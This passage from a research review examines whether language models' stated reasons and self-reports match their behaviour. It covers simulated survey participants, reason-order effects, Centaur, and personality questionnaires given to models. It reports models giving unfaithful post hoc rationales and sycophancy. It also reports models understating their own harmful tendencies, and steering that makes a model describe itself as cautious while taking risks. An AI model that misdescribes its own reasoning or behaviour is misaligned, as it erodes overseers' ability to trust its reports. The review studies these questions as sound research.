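A model that answers in a single word leaves no written steps, like an adult adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon would expect a person asked for a method in that case to fall back on general knowledge, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits that prediction. The comparison is imperfect because Claude can still draw on the internal activity that produced the 95 while it writes the explanation. A model may therefore have more to report from than a person does, if it learns to use that activity.

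Li and colleagues' results on privileged access show that some models already pass a version of Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. A second model trained on similar text is a reasonable equivalent of an observer from the same culture. But a model can also do better than that observer by working through the question again.

### Shared theories and training text

Nisbett and Wilson's account of shared theories partly applies to language models. People write down their reasons for liking stockings, parties and job applicants, so a model that learns from their text also learns which reasons sound plausible. We should expect its explanations to be accurate when the usual reason is the real one, and to leave out influences that people rarely think of, such as position.

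But those theories are mostly about people. Nisbett and Wilson stress that the theories are often true, and that people go wrong by applying them to the wrong case. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests has a fair chance of being right, because people often enjoy parties for that reason. When a model uses a human theory to explain itself, as Claude apparently did when it said it carried the 1, it applies that theory to a very different kind of system.

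People can also check a theory against private facts. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their own history, plans, feelings and focus of attention. A partygoer, for example, can at least check that their worst enemies weren't there. Most of the facts a chatbot can check about its own answer are in the conversation, where the user can read them too. The main exception is its internal activity, which Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests models can sometimes use, though unreliably.

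Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports of their reasons to be most accurate where their culture has clear rules for a judgement and they get regular feedback on whether they are following those rules. Their example is car mechanics, who can explain fairly well how they tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault. Training text can teach a model the mechanic's rule, but not whether the model itself follows it. Guo and colleagues gave a model that feedback by training it on labelled explanations of its own behaviour.

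## Can a model's reasons stand in for those of human participants?

Some researchers now have language models answer psychology studies in place of people. According to Schröder and colleagues, the usual prompt contains a description of the person to imitate (such as an American woman over 40), the material to respond to (such as a short story) and the questionnaire. Researchers using this method then analyse the model's replies as they would a participant's.

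The replies can predict human responses surprisingly well. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments that had used representative samples of Americans. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, though it exaggerated the size of the effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering results. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes another project, which based simulated participants on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The simulated participants' answers to a national survey matched the interviewees' answers 85% as well as the interviewees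 matched their own answers two weeks later.

Researchers often ask simulated participants for reasons too. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews ways of checking such simulations, some researchers treat the reasons as a sign that a simulation is realistic, while others hope they will reveal the mechanism behind an effect. Good predictions aren't enough for either use. A model might correctly predict that people will reject a product but give the price as the reason, when in fact they didn't believe the advertising.

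### Predicting, narrating and explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that researchers tend to run together.

| Claim | What the model does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision prediction | Gets people's choices right | Accurate predictions for new people or new tasks |
| Rationale generation | Writes coherent, plausible reasons for choices | Readers' judgements of the reasons |
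| Decision explanation | Identifies what led people to choose as they did | Tests of a stated cause that a mere storyteller would fail |

Good predictions and good rationales are not enough to explain people's choices. One program could predict choices while another wrote a convincing reason for each prediction. Together they would satisfy the first two rows of the table without containing any information about why people choose as they do.

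Suppose someone takes 3 points for certain over an 80% chance of 4 points, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. A model predicts this and attributes the choice to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The reason sounds expert, but a general dislike of risk or the appeal of the word "certain" would explain the choice just as well.

Wang sets four requirements for calling such an account an explanation. Researchers must name the cause the model is supposed to have identified, which here is sensitivity to losses. They must show that weaker systems would fail the same test, such as a model that is given the choice and then writes a reason for it, or one that repeats psychology textbooks. They need evidence suited to that cause, and they may claim success only for the task and population they studied.

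Researchers could test for loss sensitivity by changing the starting point. They could give people 4 points and then offer them a choice between losing 1 point for certain and a 20% chance of losing all 4. The possible totals are the same as before, so someone who cares only about totals should make the same choice. Someone who thinks in gains and losses may now prefer the gamble, because it offers a chance of losing nothing. A model's explanation based on loss aversion is supported if it correctly predicts what people choose in this new version and the rival accounts don't.

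Wang also points out that a model's rationale can faithfully describe its computation and still be wrong about people, because models and people may reach the same choice in different ways. For example, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests a theory that people first classify a purchase as for pleasure or for use, then give more weight to the features that suit that purpose. The models behaved as if they classified the purchase, but they did not reweight the features as people do.

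Some researchers object that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too, so it is unfair to hold models to a higher standard. Wang answers that psychologists don't take people's accounts at face value either.

### Do simulated reasons match the ones people give?

Predicting the reasons people would give is less ambitious than explaining their behavior, but it would still be useful. A company testing a product may only want to know which reasons customers would state, whether or not those reasons are the real ones. Researchers can check such predictions against reasons that people have written.

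Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested this with 94 women in India, who each rated three sunscreen ideas and wrote down why. Language models sorted the reasons into seven kinds, such as price and trust in the evidence, and marked each as counting for the product, against it or not at all. Adding these marks to what the researchers knew about each woman and product substantially improved predictions of how likely she was to buy it. Simulated reasons worked less well because they sounded plausible but frequently repeated the product's selling points as reasons for buying.

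The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, though. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so a complaint about the price indicates a low rating even if the price had little effect on that rating. In the strictest version of the test, the model had to guess a woman's reasons without knowing her rating. A human stranger with the same information might do no better, but the study didn't test one.

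Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used 29 real tests in which 2,073 people had compared designs for apps, websites and similar products. GPT-4.1's first choice matched people's favourite in 53% of 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2's did in 65%, but the difference between the models could be due to chance. The models' justifications were more elaborate than people's, praised the designs too much and relied on generic qualities. All three researchers work for UXtweak, the company whose platform ran the tests. It has a commercial interest in the result because it helps clients recruit human participants, but the finding about generic praise agrees with Pandey and Jajoo's.

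### Asking for the reason first

Asking for reasons can also change the choices. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 people in an American survey about affordable housing. People rated their support for a project from 1 to 4, once for a site two miles from their home and once for a site an eighth of a mile away. Support was lower for the closer site, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

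One model, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close to this figure with 0.242, but its average included large errors that mostly cancelled out. Among Republicans, the gap between owners and renters was 0.335 for people and 0.044 for the model, while among independents it was 0.326 for people and 0.500 for the model. The model's answers also varied less than people's within each group, with a typical variance only a tenth as large.

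The researchers then gave three models the same questions in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a short reason, and reason followed by choice. The table shows how often a model's answer differed from its choice-only answer, out of 360 comparisons per cell.

| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
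| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

When the reason came first, between a fifth and just over a third of the answers changed. Some would have changed anyway, because each format was a separate run and the output is partly random; the middle column shows roughly how many. For Gemma, random variation can explain very little of the change. Phi's answers changed often even when the reason came afterwards, and putting the reason first added only about 9 percentage points.

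The changes also went in different directions. Gemma's average support fell by 0.356 points and Qwen's by 0.161, while Phi's increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. All three models mentioned distance more often when they wrote the reason before choosing, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about how close the project was may have made opposition more likely, but the study didn't test this.

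A researcher who wants reasons from simulated participants therefore has a problem with either order. A reason written after the choice is post hoc, and if the reason comes first, the choices may differ from those the researcher checked against human data. We don't know whether explaining first would also change people's choices, because the survey never asked them to do so. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones may change their choices less.

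### Thinking aloud like a student

In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested whether a model can imitate a student who is thinking aloud. They used recordings of 10 university students, who made 630 remarks while working through chemistry problems in a tutoring program. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark. In one condition they gave it only the student's previous remark, and in another they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the program's feedback.

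After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole problem with formulas. When a student asked for the second hint, the model explained the full solution.

A program scored how similar the remarks were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. The model's remarks averaged 0.16 against the students' real ones, or 0.19 with the extra information. These scores are hard to judge alone, since two students working on the same step might also make quite different remarks. It is more informative to compare the remarks with the text that preceded them. On that comparison, the model's remarks scored 0.22 points higher than the students' did, and the extra information doubled the gap to 0.44.

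The model also overestimated how well the students would do. On average, it put the chance that a student would get the next step right at 69%, or 83% with the extra information, but the students got about 36% of the steps right. Its estimates were barely better than chance at separating the steps that students got right from those they got wrong.

Borchers and colleagues suspect that the model sounds unlike a student because of its training data, since chemistry texts contain many polished expert solutions and few transcripts of students talking through a problem. If they are right, a close match between the task and the training text makes the model a worse stand-in, because it writes a textbook explanation where a student would say only a few words. The experiment doesn't establish this, since the researchers didn't train a model on student recordings to see whether it improved. They also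 deliberately kept the prompt short and didn't describe how novices talk. A prompt with several sample transcripts might well produce more convincing students, though imitating how confused students talk is easier than reproducing their misunderstandings.

### Pairing objects in China and the United States

The most favourable evidence for simulated participants comes from a task psychologists have used for decades. In the task, people decide whether a monkey goes with a panda, because both are animals, or with a banana, because monkeys eat bananas. Americans tend to pair things by category, while Chinese people more often pair them by their relationship.

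*A Multi-Factor Evaluation of Fidelity in LLM-Based Cross-Cultural Surrogates* (2026) tested eight ways of simulating this difference, one for each combination of three choices: whether the prompt asked for one person's answers or a whole group's, whether the models were general-purpose or culturally aligned, and whether the researchers used one model or several. Each configuration ran 30 times, simulating 100 Americans and 100 Chinese people per run, for a total of 48,000 simulated participants.

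Five of the eight reproduced the cultural contrast, and one closely matched its size in people. Prompts for a whole group and culturally aligned models gave more accurate results. Combining different models made the results more consistent from run to run but weakened the contrast. The explanations also differed by culture, although some were illogical. These results are much better than the housing result and suggest that choosing the prompt and model carefully can make a large difference.

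The study is weaker evidence about the reasons. The contrast between the two countries is well established, so the models' training data probably describes it. A model that has learned that Chinese participants prefer relationships can produce the expected choices and then the expected reasons, which is the textbook repetition Wang describes. Asking for a whole group's answers may even encourage this by prompting the model to describe a typical sample. The study judged the explanations by their coherence, but a coherent explanation may not resemble anything that people in either country would say.

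One of the prompts also gave a sample reason. It paired a lemon with a pear rather than a grape because lemons and pears are both fruits, although grapes are fruits too. The same example appeared in the American and Chinese versions, so it can't have caused the difference between them. But it showed the models what form a reason should take, and it may have pushed both groups towards reasons based on categories.

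*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reported less encouraging results from comparing models' answers to prompts in Chinese and in English. The expected cultural pattern appeared when models had to say what caused someone's behaviour, but not when they had to group things by relationship or category. Changing only the language is a weaker way to simulate a culture than describing a participant, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

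### What Centaur's predictions support

Centaur, one of the four models that rated the reworded moral scenarios, was built to predict human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, then tested the resulting model on people whose choices they had left out of the training data. Centaur gave the choice each person actually made a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

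Centaur also handled some departures from its training data. It was trained on a version of one well-known task that told a story about spaceships, and it still predicted people's choices better than rival models when the story was about magic carpets. It again outperformed Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

These are strong results for predicting decisions, but they don't bear on reasons, because Centaur was trained only to predict which key a person pressed. Its predictions may also rely partly on patterns that have little to do with the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and it still predicted choices better than the specialised models. When they left only the sequence of key presses, it still did better on two of the four.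 People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating or alternating, which a model can use to predict choices without a description of the task.

Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. Centaur kept predicting what people had actually done, and Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions. That conclusion seems too harsh, because the record of the session was still there, and once it shows a participant pressing other keys, a good predictor should ignore the order. Centaur also did better on all four tasks with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it must have made some use of the instructions.

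The same project shows how a model's reasons can be useful without standing in for a person's. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a different model, records of people choosing between two products that four experts had rated. They asked it to explain each person's strategy in under 200 words, according to the supplement to the Centaur paper. One explanation was that the person picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

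Binz and colleagues turned this sentence into a formula. It fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In one, Product B had three positive ratings to Product A's two, but the most reliable expert favoured A, and the person chose A. People were evidently weighing the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, instead of using one only to break ties. A new formula that combined the two fitted about as well as Centaur. Its AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first formula.

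The model's explanation was wrong in an important detail but worth testing. Wang calls this hypothesis generation and counts it as a real achievement. Most of the credit for the final explanation belongs to the testing. Testing that explanation on a new group of participants would strengthen the case for it, since the researchers used the same study to improve the formula and to score it.

### A study that could tell a stand-in from a narrator

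A better test of simulated reasons would start with decisions that nobody has published. Researchers could write 30 of them, such as a school's choice between two used buses, Bus A, which is cheaper, and Bus B, which is newer. They would also write three versions of one other fact about Bus A.

| Version | Fact about Bus A |
|---|---|
| Original | A mechanic has ruled out a fault in its brakes. |
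| New meaning, similar words | A mechanic has not ruled out a fault in its brakes. |
| Same meaning, new words | Its brakes passed a full inspection. |

A simulated participant that follows meaning should respond to the last version as it does to the original and respond differently to the middle one, while one that follows wording should do the reverse. All three sentences are easy to understand, so they avoid the confusion that Dillion and colleagues found in some of the earlier rewordings. Keeping the items private keeps the results out of a model's training data, although the model can still draw on other text about buses and brakes.

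The researchers would collect human answers at the same time. With 900 people, a third could choose without giving reasons, a third could give a reason afterwards and a third could give one first. Everyone would answer all 30 items but see only one version of each. Each version would get about 100 answers in each format, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 10 points. Comparing the groups would also show whether giving a reason first changes people's choices, which the housing study couldn't show. Each simulated participant would get one real person's background and answers to a few other items, and would answer in the same three formats.

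People's stated reasons can't be treated as the truth about their decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson argued. The rewordings provide an independent check. If adding "not" makes 40% of people stop choosing Bus A, the brakes mattered to the group, whether or not anyone mentions them. Researchers could then test whether people and their simulated counterparts mention a fact more often in the items where changing it has a larger effect.

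The last part would use swapped choices and include only the real people who chose Bus B. Where a simulated counterpart chose A, the researchers would change the record to B before asking for a reason. The models will probably supply one, as Shkolnikov found with random choices. That alone wouldn't disqualify them, because most of the people in Johansson's experiment did the same. The researchers would therefore check whether the simulated reasons are closer to the real person's when the simulated participant chose B itself than when its choice was swapped.

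People who choose predictably may also give predictable reasons, so the study needs a different model for comparison, called the narrator, which would see only the item and the real person's choice. The figures below are invented.

| Share of reasons that match the real person's | Simulated participant also chose B | Simulated participant chose A, record changed to B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated participant | 60% | 40% |
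| Narrator | 50% | 45% |

Here the simulated participants do 20 points better when the choice was their own. The narrator, which made no choices, does 5 points better on the same cases, so about 5 of the 20 points probably come from those people being easier to predict. The remaining 15 would suggest that whatever led the model to its choice also shaped its reasons, in a way that resembles the person. If the two gaps were the same size, a narrator that knew people's choices could supply their reasons just as well.

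The researchers could also swap the choices of a small group of people to learn how human reasons change on these items. They would have to explain the trick afterwards and let people withdraw their data, as Wu did in a human version of the false-choice experiment. Even a clear success would apply only to this kind of decision, the population sampled and the model tested.

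## Do a model's statements about itself predict what it does?

Researchers also use what a model says to study the model itself, usually by giving it a personality questionnaire. The model reads statements such as "I worry about things" and rates from 1 to 5 how well each describes it. Researchers then score its answers as they would a person's. If the scores predicted behaviour, developers could find out how a model will act by asking it, which would take much less work than testing it in hundreds of situations.

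### What a questionnaire for people measures in a model

A model has probably read about the questionnaire it is answering. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values and morals. The models matched statements to the traits they measure with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. When asked to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

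Models could have these abilities without having seen the questionnaires in training, though the study treats them as signs that they had. Anyone who knows what "reserved" means can tell that it counts against extraversion, and can fake an extravert's answers. In a better test of memory, the models were given only a questionnaire's name and an item number and had to produce the statement. On average, their attempts were no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait was (0.31 against 0.32 on a measure of similarity), though GPT-5 reached 0.56. Most of the models seem to know what these questionnaires measure rather than their exact text. Such a model could produce whatever profile suits a helpful assistant, but the study doesn't show that models aim for a particular score when nobody asks them to.

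Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results, and its validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting the letters in people's surnames would be a reliable test of courage, because the count rarely changes, but not a valid one.

Something similar can happen with questionnaires. Suppose one model gives every statement a high number and another gives every statement a low one. Each model's answers to ten statements about worrying will be consistent, so the questionnaire will look reliable. A reversed statement such as "I keep my cool" reveals the problem, because an anxious person would disagree with it but the first model still gives it a high number.

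Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use reversed statements to separate the two influences. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to statement $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4.2 on worried statements and 1.8 on calm ones has an anxiety of 4.2 and no bias. A model that averages 4.2 and 4.0 has an anxiety of 3.1, almost exactly neutral, and a bias of 1.1.

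In one study, 56 models answered a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9 to 16% of those between people. Across a wider set of questionnaires and tasks, the models' answers looked highly reliable when few or no items were reversed, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of consistency, at most 1) of 0.85 to 0.96. When about half the items were reversed, alpha fell to around zero.

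These percentages describe differences between models, so a trait that all of them shared equally would not show up. But once the bias was removed, the models clustered near the middle of each trait, which is evidence against strong shared traits. Most of the 56 were fairly small open models. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones, though still more than the average person.

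*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports more favourable results. Repeated questionnaires produced stable profiles that differed between models, although the profiles also varied with the language of the questions. These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues because they found that a model's bias is stable, and a stable bias would produce a recognisable profile.

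### A questionnaire written for models

Human questionnaires may also ask about things that don't apply to models, such as enjoying parties. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things models do differ in, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five groups, or factors, and the final questionnaire had 100 items. All five factors were highly reliable, with an alpha of at least 0.93, and the same factors appeared in each half of the data.

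To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited these behaviours without demanding them. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, giving 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows how closely the sources' rankings of the models agreed.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and people's ratings | People's and models' ratings |
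|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, engages | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refuses unclear requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .51 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of them was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Guardedness is the clearest example of the mismatch because the raters agreed most on this factor. Their agreement shows that the models did differ in guardedness, but the models' self-reports didn't reflect the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

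Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is fairly high given how noisy the ratings were, but the interval runs from −.18 to .70, and Contreras estimates that confirming the correlation would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

The behaviour test used only four requests for each factor, so it may have missed some real agreement. But the self-reports didn't agree with each other either. The questionnaire pool included scenarios in which a model chose what it would do, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies.

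People's self-reports don't predict their behaviour very well either. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlated between about 0 and .20, so the models' correlation of .09 is within the range found for people. However, human questionnaires have other evidence to support them, because Big Five scores predict outcomes such as divorce and career success years later.

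### Where the human links between traits and behaviour break down

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality is linked to behaviour in models as it is in people. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then set them tasks involving risk, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

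More of the links were significant than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the questionnaires may contain some information about behaviour, although the result is usually read as showing that self-reports predict nothing. Even so, someone who relied on the human findings to interpret a score would be wrong about half the time.

The study also compared six models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training made the models' self-reports much steadier, reducing variation in their Big Five scores by about 40%. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly changed how it described itself but had little or no consistent effect on its sycophancy. Both results suggest training and prompts can change a model's self-description without changing its behaviour to match.

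### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Big Five statements are poor predictors of any single action, so the questionnaires in these studies may have been too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared these questionnaires with questions about what someone intends to do in a specific situation, based on the theory of planned behaviour. The model rates its intention to flip cards carefully in the card game it is about to play, rather than a general statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

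The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks and varied the settings, the instructions and the strategy the questions described. They then checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers. The table shows the average correlations with the questions and the task in the same conversation and in separate ones.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 |
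| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour. The most predictive Big Five traits had correlations of only .06 to .07. For implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to be fair gave more stereotyped answers. The stated intention is therefore misleading, though a researcher who knew about the reversal could still use it to predict behaviour.

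When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and for most models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations overall. Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for the link. Some lasting feature of the model may cause both the self-report and the behaviour, in which case the link should survive in a new conversation. Or the questionnaire may act as an instruction, so that a model asked about resisting other people's opinions then resists them. For sycophancy the evidence favours the second explanation, because a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in the conversation was unrelated to its behaviour without it.

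So a closer match between question and test does help, but "match" covers two things here. Asking about the same behaviour makes the question more relevant. Putting it in the same conversation lets it influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. (Neither is the same as a match between the test and the training text.)

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, more directly tested the effect of a match in content. They had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One prediction, for example, was how often they would abandon a correct answer on a given subject when a user objected. The average correlation between the predictions and what the models did was .04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and .24 when they saw the exact questions from the evaluation.

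But the improvement had little to do with self-knowledge. The models' answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (.28), and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it slightly better (.35). A closer match gave the models more information to reason from, but an observer could use that information equally well. The models therefore fail the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, at least without the special training that Guo and colleagues used. Asking about "you" did change the answers on harmful behaviours, where the models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

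A model's self-reports may not predict its behavior even when both concern the same content. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as statements about the advice a model gives, then turned each one into realistic dilemmas. Across 25 models, the self-reports predicted the advice poorly. Models often agreed that people should think before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. These answers don't always contradict each other, since someone can believe in thinking first and still recommend acting quickly when an offer is about to expire.

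### Changing the self-report without the behaviour

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for a common cause of self-reports and behaviour inside the network. They added patterns of activity to four open models while the models answered questionnaires or played games of risk. Patterns taken from descriptions of a risk-loving person changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and the behaviour in none. Patterns taken from the model's own choices in a game changed its behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on its self-reports.

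The researchers could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks by combining the two kinds of pattern. Attempts to push self-report and behaviour in opposite directions succeeded in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. That should have been much harder if one internal disposition governed both. But the models had only 7 to 8 billion weights and the experiment covered one trait, so the connection between self-report and behaviour could be stronger in a larger model or one trained to describe itself.

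### The two-process theory

If these questionnaires don't measure behaviour, something else must explain their consistent results. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single dimension, which it calls the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across 45 human questionnaires. This dimension roughly reflects how far a model presents itself as having experiences.

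Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, argue that this dimension combines two effects of post-training. In persona installation, training teaches the model to describe itself as warm, absorbed and interested in meaning, so it agrees with statements like "even little things can make me happy". In attribution gating, training discourages the model from claiming distress, loss of control or a desire for power, although it can still readily express these when playing a person.

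The theory predicts that the two dimensions will reappear when the questions are reworded and that training will affect them differently. The researchers tested the first prediction on 41 of the original models, using three versions of a questionnaire that shared no text. Scores for the same dimension correlated at .84 across versions, compared with .27 for different dimensions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models that claimed the least distress averaged .19 for agreement with statements expressing distress when answering as themselves, and .47 when simulating a person. This supports the idea of a gate, since these models could produce the answers but didn't apply them to themselves.

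To test the effect of training, the researchers gave the final questionnaire to 206 open models, including 67 pairs in which one model was the base version of the other. The warm self-description increased in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average. Claims of distress changed by only .04 on average, although some pairs shifted a lot in each direction. Larger trained models claimed less distress, but size made no clear difference among base models. The researchers noticed this relationship only during the analysis, so it needs a fresh test.

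The evidence for persona installation is fairly strong but has two weak points. Base models can't use a chat format, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the format. Also, only four of the 24 statements on each scale were reversed, so the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe could have affected the scores. But a general increase in agreement should have raised scores on both scales, and only one rose much.

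Plisiecki and colleagues make claims only about how models present themselves, and they did not test behaviour. Their theory would fit Contreras's results, because training can change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. The theory also implies that models trained for a different role would show different dimensions, but nobody has tested this.

### Screening answers before interpreting them

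Clinical psychologists check for careless or distorted answers before they interpret a personality test. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes a similar check for models and tries it on their confidence in single answers. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct.

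Cacioli adapted six checks from clinical tests. One flags a model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, since its decision to keep an answer then says almost nothing about whether the answer is right. Another compares how often a model withdraws right and wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{RBS}=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{incorrect})$$

A positive value means the model withdraws its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Four of the 20 models failed at least one of the strictest checks. Among the other 16, the average correlation between keeping an answer and being right was .18, compared with −.20 for the four that failed.

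Cacioli presents that contrast as independent support for the checks, but the reasoning is partly circular. A positive RBS guarantees a negative correlation between keeping an answer and being right, and three of the four models failed on RBS. One of those three, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of −.80, the strongest in the study but in the wrong direction. If its "keep" and "withdraw" answers were swapped, they would be an excellent guide to its mistakes. A mix-up between the two labels could produce such a result.

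Screening is still sensible, and reversed statements can screen questionnaire answers. But screening can only rule answers out. Contreras's models answered consistently and almost never refused, but their self-reports didn't predict what they did. A model that passes in one format may also fail in another. For 12 of the 20 models, Cacioli got inconsistent results depending on whether the model judged its answer afterwards or chose how to proceed beforehand.

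### From questionnaires to reasons for single decisions

These findings apply only partly to the reasons a model gives for a single decision. Questionnaire items are about a general tendency, and the conversation usually contains no example of it. When a model explains a decision, the question and its answer are in its context, and it may be able to use some of the internal activity that led to the answer. A model could therefore be wrong about how cautious it generally is but right about why it refused a particular request. Written reasons also have no direct equivalent of the bias towards high or low numbers.

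The reliance on general knowledge is more likely to carry over to explanations. Blandfort and Pawar's models described AI agents in general when asked about themselves, much as Randl's models picked the words that people would consider important. The flattering bias may carry over too, so that models that understate how often they give in to users also leave out a user's pressure when they explain why they changed an answer. The small models in Eftekharizadeh's study rarely mentioned the expert who had swayed them, but that could be a general failure to detect influences rather than a flattering bias.

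Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving the same models both kinds of test. They would ask each model how often an expert's opinion changes its answers, measure how often this happens, and then ask the model for its reasons in those cases. If the models with the most accurate estimates also mentioned the expert most often, a questionnaire could help identify models whose reasons deserve more trust. Researchers could also compare a harmless influence, such as the order of the options, with an embarrassing one to see whether the models leave out mainly what makes them look bad.
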